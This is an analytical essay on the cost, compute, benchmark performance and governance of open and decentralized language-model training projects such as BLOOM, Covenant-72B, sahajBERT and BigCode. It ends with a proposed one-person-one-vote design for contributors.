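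The labor is harder to price. The project lasted about a year and a half, most people took part without pay, and no count of their hours is known. If each of the 365 contributors whose work Akiki and colleagues could trace gave two hours a week for 18 months, the total would be about 57,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. At $40 an hour, that time would be worth $2.3 million, about as much as the processors for the final run. The true weekly average could easily be a third as high or three times as high. When employees of universities and companies worked on BLOOM during office hours, their employers also paid for some of this time without being asked.

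Hugging Face paid the two program managers, one full-time and one part-time, and the staff who worked on engineering and data. If the part-time manager worked half-time throughout, the two managers contributed a little over two years of work, compared with 30 years from volunteers. Akiki and colleagues still strongly recommend that similar projects put significant resources into these roles early. Volunteers fit BigScience around their other deadlines, so someone had to keep track of late work.

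### What the deadline cost

Because the slot on Jean Zay was fixed, the data groups worked in parallel on steps that depended on one another, and some had to start with material that others hadn't finished. This seems to have affected the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Its developers first trained it on a part of ROOTS that still contained duplicates. Some web addresses appeared so often that the tokenizer treated a whole address as a single token, which wasted space in its vocabulary. The developers removed the repeated lines and trained it again. Retraining a tokenizer takes little compute, but the same mistake in the corpus for the final run would have wasted much more.

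The modeling group made a more lasting compromise. Its early 104-billion-parameter runs, on older processors, kept breaking down. Adding a normalization layer, which rescales the numbers near the start of the model, made training stable. But in experiments on small models, the layer worsened performance on tasks given without worked examples, the ability the group had chosen to optimize. The group kept the layer in BLOOM anyway. The final run used newer processors and a number format that can represent a much wider range of values, and Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge that this format may have made the layer unnecessary. Testing that at full size would have used up part of the grant, and a failed run would have used up more, so keeping the layer was a sensible precaution.

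New scaling laws, which estimate how large a model should be for a given amount of computing, appeared during the run. They suggested that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. BLOOM's size was already fixed by then. ROOTS had about 341 billion tokens, so the team repeated 25 billion of them, for a total of 366 billion.

### What a narrower project could have skipped

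Akiki and colleagues think a project whose only goal was a multilingual model could have used far fewer people. It would have needed some of the modeling groups, the engineering group, and enough people to filter an existing collection such as OSCAR. BLOOM's contributor list names 60 people under engineering, architecture and tokenization, about a sixth of the 365 contributors.

Such a project could have skipped the hackathons for finding sources, the negotiations with data providers, the charter, the license, and a week-long event at which 30 legal scholars studied how different countries' laws applied to language models. Akiki and colleagues point out that it would then have missed the goals of responsibility and inclusivity, which were the reason for working this way.

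Hardly any of this work needed a supercomputer. A narrower project would have saved people a great deal of time and been easier to plan, but its computing bill would have been nearly the same. Participatory governance therefore required mostly labor and coordination from BigScience, and the labor came largely from the people who wanted that governance.

### The price of a place in Covenant-72B

BigScience participants gave their time. Lidin and colleagues expected each Covenant-72B peer to have at least eight B200 processors. Rental prices vary with the provider and contract length, so the $4 an hour per processor used here is a working assumption. Every dollar figure below rises or falls with it.

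8 processors × 24 hours × $4 = $768 a day

The last pretraining version of the model comes from round 6,190, somewhat later than average participation would suggest. That many rounds take about 91 days without interruptions, so a peer that stayed for the whole run would have spent about $70,000, or $52,000 at $3 an hour and about $105,000 at $6. Most peers joined for only part of the run. If 70 of them shared the work, the average stay was about a month and cost around $24,000.

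An average of 24.4 active peers with eight processors each comes to about 426,000 GPU-hours.

| How the peers' processors spent their time | GPU-hours | Share | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that went into the model | 279,000 | 65% | $1.12 million |
| Training that did not | 124,000 | 29% | $0.50 million |
| Exchanging results | 23,000 | 6% | $0.09 million |
| Total | 426,000 | 100% | $1.71 million |

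This is a rough estimate. Some peers had more than eight processors, which would raise the total. A peer that copied someone else's submission may have done no training, which would lower the figure in the second row.

Training that never reached the model used about five times as much processor time as communication, even though slow connections are the usual objection to training over the internet. Some of this unused training made the run more reliable, as BLOOM's 32 spare processors did. But BLOOM's spares were 8 percent of its processors, whereas the work of 31 percent of Covenant-72B's active peers went unused in an average round. The peers' processors would have to cost roughly 30 percent less per hour than those in a cluster with BLOOM's share of spares to provide as much useful training for the same money. That is possible, because such clusters also need expensive networking, but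 Lidin and colleagues give no costs to compare.

The reported communication time of 70 seconds per round for 20 peers also needs some explanation. Each peer was limited to downloading at 500 megabits per second and uploading at 110. A compressed submission is about 2 gigabytes, so at those speeds a peer would need about two and a half minutes to upload its own and ten minutes to download the other 19. If the limits apply separately to each of a peer's eight processors, the total is close to the reported time. Otherwise, a peer with that connection would have spent more than a third of its time waiting.

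The estimate leaves out the validator, which needs hardware that can run the whole model, and the fine-tuning, which Covenant AI did separately.

### Who pays the peers?

Bittensor pays miners in newly issued tokens. When miners sell these tokens to cover their rent, the buyers are paying for the training. Existing holders may also pay if the added supply lowers the token's price.

Lidin and colleagues don't report what the peers earned, but we can calculate what they would have needed to cover the rent on their processors. At $768 a day each, 24.4 peers spent about $18,700 a day. Miners receive 41 percent of the tokens a subnet issues to participants, so the subnet would have had to issue tokens worth about $45,700 a day. Validators and their backers would have received $18,700 of this, and the subnet's owner $8,200. Over 91 days, the new tokens would have been worth about $4.2 million,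 or about two and a half times the cost of renting the processors.

Peers may have accepted less, perhaps because some owned processors they had no better use for and others hoped the tokens would rise in value. They risked losing money, and those who had kept their tokens lost up to 40 percent of the value when Covenant AI left Bittensor. BigScience volunteers could waste a lot of time but were unlikely to lose money.

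### Runs with other ways of paying

INTELLECT-1's 42-day run relied on processors donated by companies and individuals, whom Jaghouar and colleagues thank. Its communication was slower than Covenant-72B's. Nodes spent 17 percent of their time exchanging results when they were spread across North America, Europe and Asia, compared with about 4 percent when all of them were in the United States. Every few days, the whole run stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while a new node downloaded the model. Once, four of 12 nodes dropped out at the same time, and the team went back to a saved version of the model, losing the training done since.

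Pluralis-8B was far cheaper to join. A contributor whose graphics card drew 400 watts for all 40 days would have used 384 kilowatt-hours, which would cost perhaps $60 to $120. The low cost helps only people who already own a suitable card, but many more people own one than could spend $768 a day.

In return, the company bore more of the cost. According to Avraham and colleagues, Pluralis ran the first 5,000 steps entirely on its own machines. After opening the run, it kept 44 of them working on the model, alongside at most about 60 from contributors. Per unit of rated computing power, the run processed 63 percent as much text as a centralized run on H100s, so it needed about 1.6 times as much capacity for the same work. The extra capacity is less wasteful if the cards would otherwise have sat idle.

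### Similar amounts of arithmetic

Developers often estimate the computing that went into a model with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

BLOOM: 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³

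Covenant-72B: 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

The rule leaves out some of the computation. It gives 2.6 × 10²² for Pluralis-8B, while Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²², about a fifth more. An error of that size is nearly as large as the gap between BLOOM and Covenant-72B, although it would probably shift both estimates in the same direction.

| | BLOOM | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
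| Operations | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Tokens per parameter | 2.1 | 15 |
| GPU-hours | 1.08 million (A100) | About 426,000 (B200) |
| Electricity | 433 MWh | About 430 MWh |
| Processors at assumed rates | $2.2 million | $1.7 million |

The electricity figure for Covenant-72B assumes that each B200 drew 1,000 watts, roughly its rated maximum. Covenant-72B's emissions could range from similar to BLOOM's to several times higher, depending on where the peers' machines were.

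The two jobs took nearly the same amount of computation, so a few dozen peers on the internet can now do as much arithmetic as part of a national supercomputer did in 2022. That is an achievement for decentralized training, but both jobs are small by 2026 standards. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3 405B in 2024, and the largest developers have presumably gone well beyond that.

This comparison doesn't show that one project was more efficient than the other. Each B200-hour produced about three times as many useful operations as an A100-hour on Jean Zay, but the B200 is a much newer processor. We also shouldn't expect the two models to be equally good, because BLOOM had more than twice as many parameters and was trained on a third as much text. Operations don't measure governance either, since BigScience would have needed just as many to train BLOOM on a corpus that one person had picked.

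### How good were the models?

Lidin and colleagues tested the two earlier decentralized models and two trained in ordinary clusters, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly without worked examples in the prompt. The first row comes from the rule above.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
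| Operations (× 10²³) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B used a little over half as much computing as LLaMA-2-70B, and did about as well on two of these tests and worse on the other two. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so Covenant AI could draw on three more years of research on training data. The special mixture at the end of pretraining raised Covenant-72B's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1 using little more than 1 percent of the tokens, while most of its other scores fell slightly.

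Computing power alone doesn't determine these scores. Consilience used almost five times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 and did worse on every test, though Nous Research had deliberately avoided data designed to raise test scores. Both were whitelisted runs over the internet, so the difference most likely comes from the data and training methods their coordinators chose.

The fine-tuned Covenant-72B scored higher than K2's chat version on a test of following precise instructions (64.7 percent to 45.5 percent) but lower on grade-school math problems (63.9 percent to 79.0 percent). It beat LLaMA-2's chat version on both, but the researchers tested LLaMA-2 without its usual conversation format, which may have lowered its scores.

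INTELLECT-1 performed respectably for its size. Given five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, above the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (35.1 percent) but well below the 13-billion-parameter version (46.9 percent). Meta had released both LLaMA models more than a year earlier.

BLOOM was an average model for 2022. On the HELM benchmark, its accuracy was roughly level with the original GPT-3 and behind OPT and several newer models. On a test of writing short programs, its first attempt was right 15.5 percent of the time, almost the same rate as GPT-NeoX, which has about a ninth as many parameters. It did better than OPT at summarizing articles in several languages. Le Scao and colleagues wrote their prompts in advance without refining them on the model, so their tests show what a new user might get rather than the best BLOOM could do.

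### Did governance make BLOOM weaker?

OPT-175B is the closest thing to a control for BLOOM, because Meta released it in the same year, at almost the same size, without a public workshop. On a set of English comprehension tasks, BLOOM generally scored below OPT when given no worked examples, and matched or beat it when given one. Smaller versions of the two models also showed no consistent difference. Le Scao and colleagues conclude that training on many languages did not limit BLOOM's English. That is a generous reading, because both models were close to guessing on many of these tasks, which would hide any gap between them. HELM is better evidence, and OPT scored higher than BLOOM on it.

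That gap in English reflects every difference between the two models, including their data, languages, design and the way the teams made decisions. The languages could explain much of it. English was 30 percent of ROOTS, so BLOOM probably saw around 110 billion tokens of it. Covenant-72B saw roughly ten times as much, which gave it a large advantage on English tests. Participants had wanted the other languages, so the loss in English was partly a result of their choice and not a failure of the process. BLOOM's additional normalization layer may also have hurt its performance, but the team added it because of the engineering risks of a very large run.

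BLOOM probably looks weak beside later models mainly because it was trained on too few tokens. People often summarize the new scaling laws as about 20 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM had 2.1. With the same number of operations, BigScience could have followed that rule by training a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. The founders had settled on a model of roughly 100 billion parameters or more before most participants arrived, and the older scaling laws supported that choice, so governance had little to do with it.

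Governance would have mattered more if BigScience had tried to follow the new scaling laws. ROOTS held less than a third of the text that the smaller model needed, and 38 percent of ROOTS already came from a web crawl. Participants would have been very unlikely to find another 800 billion tokens by asking newspapers for permission. Taking all the additional text from web crawls would probably have given BigScience a better model, but the natural-language sources that people had chosen would have fallen from about half of the corpus to about 15 percent.

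## Can contributed hardware be combined with a say over the model?

BigScience's volunteers could choose text without lending a processor, while Covenant-72B's peers lent processors but had no part in choosing the text. A few other projects have asked the same people to do both, or have given contributors some kind of vote.

### sahajBERT: speakers who lent their machines

*Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes how volunteers trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model. Bengali has more than 230 million native speakers but had few pretrained models. The researchers, from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities, recruited 30 Bengali-speaking volunteers and 10 other people.

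Joining took little money or skill. Volunteers could run a ready-made notebook on free cloud services such as Google Colab, so they didn't need their own GPU. They used 91 devices in total, usually 15 to 35 at a time, and the organizers added 16 rented cloud GPUs. Each device processed examples at its own pace. Once the group had processed 4,096 examples, the devices averaged their results and updated the model, so a slow machine contributed less without holding up the others. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight data-center GPUs.

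The researchers then tested how well the model found names in text and sorted news articles by topic. The score for finding names combines the share of names the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

| Model | Finding names | Sorting news |
|---|---|---|
| bnRoBERTa (Bengali only) | 82.3 | 80.9 |
| IndicBERT (12 languages) | 92.5 | 74.5 |
| XLM-R (100 languages) | 96.5 | 90.1 |
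| sahajBERT | 95.5 | 92.0 |
| sahajBERT-XL | 96.6 | 92.9 |

sahajBERT's result was very good for a model trained on borrowed machines, since it has about 17 million parameters and XLM-R has 560 million. Fourteen volunteers later trained the larger sahajBERT-XL in 22 days.

Many Bengali speakers took part, but they had limited influence over the model. Before the run, the organizers asked them to check how the software standardized Bengali characters and where it split sentences. This was useful because a splitter that doesn't recognize the Bengali full stop could treat a whole paragraph as one sentence. Participants also chose the model's name in a poll, the only vote that Diskin and colleagues mention. The researchers picked the language, the design and apparently the corpus, which combined Bengali Wikipedia with web text from OSCAR. They doubled Wikipedia's weight, so it supplied 23 percent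 of the documents. The tests came from an existing benchmark. A volunteer who thought the model needed more fiction could have said so in the group chat, but had no procedure for getting it added.

On the scale of influence, the speakers were consulted about text processing and informed about most of the rest. One participant, Tanmoy Sarkar, took a larger role by helping to organize the experiment, hosting the machine through which newcomers joined the sahajBERT-XL run, and contributing to its evaluation code. He seems to have gained that role by doing the work, and nothing suggests that it depended on how many processors he had.

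The project also had a list of participants that could serve as an electoral roll, which a fair vote would need. Volunteers gave the organizers their Hugging Face usernames, moderators added them to the list, and a server issued each volunteer a temporary pass. This was meant to keep out attackers and give people credit. The leaderboard would have been a worse basis for voting. It ranked people by the number of examples their machines had processed, so a speaker who had only checked the sentence splitter would have scored zero. Diskin and colleagues admit that it overlooked peers who helped without contributing a GPU.

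sahajBERT could combine speakers and hardware owners because it was tiny. Covenant-72B has more than 4,000 times as many parameters, and few of the people who care about Bengali have eight B200s. sahajBERT also learned only to fill in missing words, so there was no chatbot manner or refusal policy for anyone to vote on.

### Petals: control for the borrower

Max Ryabinin and Alexander Borzunov, who had worked on sahajBERT, later helped build Petals, a hardware-sharing system that grew out of BigScience. It addressed the problem that anyone could download BLOOM but hardly anyone could run it. Even at one byte per weight, BLOOM is 176 gigabytes, so it needs at least eight consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each.

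Petals divides a model's layers among volunteers' machines, much as Pluralis's Agora does. But the model in Petals is already trained, and users run it to generate text.

Users can also adapt the model by training a small set of extra parameters, which stay on their own computer, while the shared weights remain fixed. A Basque teacher could use strangers' processors to adapt BLOOM for correcting essays without changing anyone else's version. This gives people who could never afford the hardware a limited way to fork the model.

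The teacher chooses the training text and objective for this adaptation, whether or not she lends a processor. People who lend processors choose which model to host and when to switch off, but they have no known vote on what users do with the model, and BigScience had already made all the decisions about BLOOM. Because Petals gives influence to the people who borrow hardware, it is a poor template for rewarding those who lend it.

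### BigCode: a narrower project with a working opt-out

BigCode, the successor project that builds models for writing software, kept much of BigScience's structure but took no hardware from outsiders. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) traces the project to a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. The two companies signed a research agreement and then invited others to join. Before the launch, ServiceNow had spent several months collecting code, and the organizers had set the main goal of building a model that could match OpenAI's Codex.

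By May 2023, BigCode had 675 participants, including 629 researchers, from 62 countries. A third of the participants were in the United States. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit, although the project also invited outside experts to some discussions.

| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a working group | Any participant, using a template | Any participant, if the steering committee approved |
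| Settling disagreements | Consensus, with core organizers stepping in at times | The group first, then its lead, then the steering committee |
| Processors | A public supercomputer | The two companies' own clusters |
| Personal details | Fixed patterns, applied to web text | A trained detector, applied to the training code |
| Removing someone's data | Proposed, with no working procedure before training | A working procedure before training |
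| License | Prohibited uses | Prohibited uses, and a duty to keep the documentation |

BigCode narrowed participation mostly by giving the companies more formal power. Its steering committee had one leader from each company, and the core team came from their staff. But this arrangement was clear from the start, so volunteers could look up who would decide when consensus failed, which BigScience volunteers had to guess.

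BigCode also built the kind of name detector that BigScience had abandoned. It paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries a total of $39,000 to mark names, passwords and other private details in code samples, and trained the detector on the results. The workers had no say in the project.

BigCode's most original contribution was a way for programmers to opt out of having their code used for training. It trained its StarCoder models on The Stack, a collection of public code with permissive licenses. In November 2022 it released "Am I in The Stack", a search tool that let people look up their own code and ask for its removal. At first, according to the paper *The Stack* (2022), a programmer had to fill in a form, accept an invitation to a private repository and open a request there. BigCode later cut this to two clicks for anyone already logged in to GitHub, the site that hosted the code.

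BigCode removed the repositories of the 44 people who had opted out by the time it prepared StarCoder's training data. That is a tiny number for a 6.4-terabyte collection, but it doesn't mean that everyone else agreed, since programmers had only about three months to hear about the opt-out tool and act before the cutoff in February 2023. Some of those who opted out said BigCode should have asked permission first, and others thought it unfair to use their code without payment.

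BigCode also ran interviews and workshops with 50 people. Everyone interviewed liked the tool, and nobody wanted to opt out. But most came from North America and Europe, and people who attend workshops on data rights probably know more about the subject than the average programmer. Their main conclusion, that it is better to know and to have a choice, supports having such a tool even if hardly anyone uses it.

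Developers who opted out could still have code in the collection, because permissive licenses let others copy it into their own repositories. BigCode required people who downloaded The Stack to update to the newest usable version, which is roughly what BigScience's data governance group had hoped to achieve through contracts. But updating the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the 44 requests that arrived in time had more effect than any that came later.

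A programmer therefore had the final say, the fourth step of the scale, over one repository, but no say over the model unless they joined the project as a researcher. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that BigCode's decisions always favored the more responsible option, even when this hindered adoption or research. This is the project's own assessment, and it would be more convincing with a list of the decisions and the options rejected.

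### Collective-1: votes over data

Vana, a company that runs a blockchain network for personal data, comes closer to combining contributions with votes. Its users put information such as Reddit posts, health records or car data into shared pools called DataDAOs. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group run through programs on a blockchain, usually with votes by token holders. According to MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, Vana had more than a million users and more than 20 active pools.

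In March 2025, Vana announced that it would build Collective-1 with Flower Labs, which makes software for training models on data in many places. Vana called Collective-1 the first "user-owned foundation model" and promised that people would keep "complete ownership and control over their information". CSET's *These Startups Are Building Advanced AI Models Without Data Centers* (2025), a notice about a WIRED article, adds that the project used GPUs around the world and both public and private data.

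The votes cover less than this language suggests. According to Vana's *What are DataDAOs?*, token holders decide how a pool checks incoming data, what its economic terms are and who can use it. Vana also lists votes on a pool's strategy and how to divide rewards among creators, contributors and people who stake tokens. When the Reddit pool launched, The Block's *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data* gave renting the data to AI companies as an example of what members could vote on. None of these votes concerns a model's filters, fine-tuning, tests or license.

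*Using Vana and Flower Together* (Flower, 2025) describes a system in which a developer starts a training job and the network finds the right data pools and a server to combine their results. In a manual version, pools can join by accepting an invitation. Each pool trains on its own data and sends back changes to the model, and the developer gets the finished model and pays the contributors. A pool that could turn down an invitation would have a veto over the use of its own data, much like a programmer who opts out of The Stack. But members of a health pool who wanted the model to be cautious about diagnoses would need to persuade the developer.

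These pools count votes by token rather than by person. Members of rDataDAO, the Reddit pool, approved a new governance token with 4.72 million tokens in favor and about 7,000 against. Their vote on moving to Vana's main network had 1.33 million tokens in favor and 45,000 against. The totals don't show whether those tokens belonged to thousands of Reddit users or a handful of investors. Han (2025), in *A Review of DAO Governance*, identifies token-weighted voting as a general weakness of DAOs. Large holders, known as whales, may want different things from the smaller holders who use the service, and can outvote them.

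Vana's pools show that people can vote on how the data they contribute is used. It is unclear whether Vana and Flower Labs ever finished Collective-1, and there is no known vote on its design.

### How common is shared control?

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects, including Meta's Llama, Ai2's OLMo and BigScience. Volunteers contributed a lot to several of these projects, but a core team usually made the important decisions.

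More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a multilingual project from the nonprofit arm of the company Cohere. Contributors chose how involved to be and could take leading roles, while staff set the structure and deadlines. Volunteers for Bielik, a Polish model, built tools for collecting data and gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys on toxicity, but the founders made the critical decisions about training. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, let people run their own projects, but its staff made the final decisions about its most widely used software because thousands of people relied on it and a careless change could break their work.

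The study is also clearer than earlier accounts about who had final authority in BigScience. Linåker and colleagues report that it rested with Hugging Face's chief scientific officer, the post held by Thomas Wolf, and that only the company dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. They also report that 12 to 45 Hugging Face employees worked on the project full-time. Over 18 months, that would be 18 to 68 person-years of work, compared with a rough estimate of 30 for the volunteers. Hugging Face may therefore have supplied as much labor as everyone else combined.

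None of the 14 projects clearly gave outsiders the final say over its main model, though Aya perhaps came closest. The researchers had looked for well-established projects with open collaboration, so shared control is probably even rarer among open models in general. Most projects open up to outsiders only after release, when the corpus, and usually the post-training data, is already fixed.

### Can public accountability replace mass participation?

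A public institution answers to a government, and through it to voters, so it might not need 1,200 volunteers to act in the public interest. Apertus is a good test of this. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. They excluded websites from the training data if the owners had objected to AI crawlers, even when the objection came after the crawl.

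The training data covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, a national language of Switzerland with tens of thousands of speakers. Basque speakers in BigScience had to organize to get their language into the corpus, but a public institution with a duty to the whole country had its own reason to include Romansh. Accountability seems to have worked about as well as participation in getting these languages included.

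It works less well for anyone who disagrees with a particular choice. A Romansh speaker who dislikes the sources can write to the developers or to a member of parliament, but the contents of a training corpus won't decide a Swiss election. Speakers of most of the other languages can't vote in Switzerland, and most of them would be at the first step on the scale of influence.

Other publicly funded developers seem to understand accountability mainly as a duty to publish. A developer at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that the library releases whatever it is allowed to because the government pays for it. The German project OpenGPT-X used 800,000 GPU-hours of publicly funded computing to train its Teuken-7B model, and a developer there also described the release as giving something back to taxpayers. A grant agreement divided the project's work among ten organizations.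 The public can inspect and adapt published models, but taxpayers had no part in deciding how the models should behave.

### A minimal combined design

No known project lets the people who lend hardware vote on the model they are training, but the necessary parts exist. sahajBERT had a list of verified participants, BigScience let small groups of speakers add a language, and BigCode let people withdraw their data before training. Covenant-72B's scoring system can enforce any choice of training text, regardless of who makes it.

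The design should have as few votes as possible, because a training run can't stop every week for a debate. A developer from EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience's committees took "a lot of work, a lot of time". The coordinator would keep control of the model's architecture, the code, security and the schedule. Members would vote on the five decisions that shape a model's values.

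| Decision | Who decides | When the choice freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and sources | All members; any three fluent speakers can add a language | Before hardware owners commit |
| Filtering | Speakers for their own language; all members for common rules | Before pretraining |
| Training objective and post-training data | All members, after seeing samples | Before fine-tuning |
| Evaluation | All members | Before pretraining |
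| Release terms | All members, by a two-thirds majority | Before hardware owners commit |

Anyone could become a member by contributing a small fixed amount of work, such as 20 hours of processor time or five hours of checking text. Each member would have one vote, no matter how much more they contributed. A company could lend any number of machines but would name one person to vote for it. Its employees could also join as individuals, but staff of any one organization, including the coordinator, could hold no more than a tenth of the votes.

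The timing of these decisions matters as much as the votes. Hardware owners should know the corpus and the license before they commit their machines, so they can decline if they object. Members should choose the tests before training, because afterwards they would be tempted to pick the ones on which the model did well. They should vote separately on the special text mixture used at the end of pretraining, since late text can have a large effect relative to its amount.

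Once a choice was frozen, the coordinator could remove illegal or private material but would need a new vote to change anything else. INTELLECT-1's late change to its data mixture would have required such a vote. If members missed a deadline, the last draft they had approved would take effect, a rule that BigScience lacked.

Majority votes could still leave small languages with almost no training data. A simple protection would be to train on their text several times. If BigScience had used its text in all 21 Niger-Congo languages four times, the corpus would have grown by less than 0.1 percent. This might not have made BLOOM good at Yoruba, but it would have taken so little extra compute that speakers of these languages shouldn't have had to win a vote for it.

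### One vote per GPU or one per person?

Suppose a project with 61 members has to decide whether to add Nigerian newspapers to its corpus. A cloud company has lent more than half of the processors and doesn't want the delay.

| Members | Number | Processors | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 1 | 160 | 0 | 1 |
| Owners with eight processors each | 10 | 80 | 4 | 6 |
| Owners with one processor each | 30 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
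| Linguists and testers with none | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 61 | 270 | 46 | 15 |

With one vote per processor, the linguists have no votes, although they probably know the most about the newspapers. The proposal gets 56 votes, 32 from the four larger owners in favor and 24 from the 24 smaller ones. The other side has 214 (160 + 48 + 6), so the proposal fails with 21 percent. It would have failed even if every other member had supported it, because the company alone has 59 percent of the votes.

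With one vote per person, the proposal passes by 46 to 15.

A compromise is to give each owner votes equal to the square root of their number of processors. The company then has about 12.6 votes, owners of eight have 2.8 and owners of one have 1. The proposal fails by 35.3 votes to 35.6. This rule weakens the company a great deal but still excludes the linguists. It also rewards cheating, because 160 processors registered under 160 names would have 160 votes.

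One vote per person has the same weakness if nobody checks who the members are. The company would need only 33 accounts to defeat the newspapers by 47 to 46. Long and colleagues warn that the owner of several machines can pose as several participants, though their concern is theft of the model. Covenant-72B's defense against repeat registration would not help, because the company has real processors doing honest work behind every account.

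The project therefore has to check people separately from machines. Moderators could do that by hand for sahajBERT's 40 volunteers. A larger project would need stricter proof of identity than a username, and that requirement would put off people who value their privacy. It could still accept processors from anonymous owners, as permissionless runs do now, and require identification only from those who want to vote.

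Even with equal votes, the company would have more influence than the other members because it could leave. Without its 160 processors, the run would take about two and a half times as long, so the other members might drop the newspapers to keep the company, even after winning the vote. Freezing the corpus before owners commit their processors would move that bargaining to the start, when the project could still look for other processors or plan a smaller model. The project could also hold back part of each owner's payment until the end of the run.

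Payment could still be proportional to the hardware each owner contributes. If the model earned money for its contributors, the company could receive 59 percent of the hardware owners' share while having one vote in 61. The company might reject those terms, and the project would then have to rely on smaller owners. Members should also need the hardware owners' consent to extend the run, since those without processors could otherwise vote to use electricity that other people pay for.
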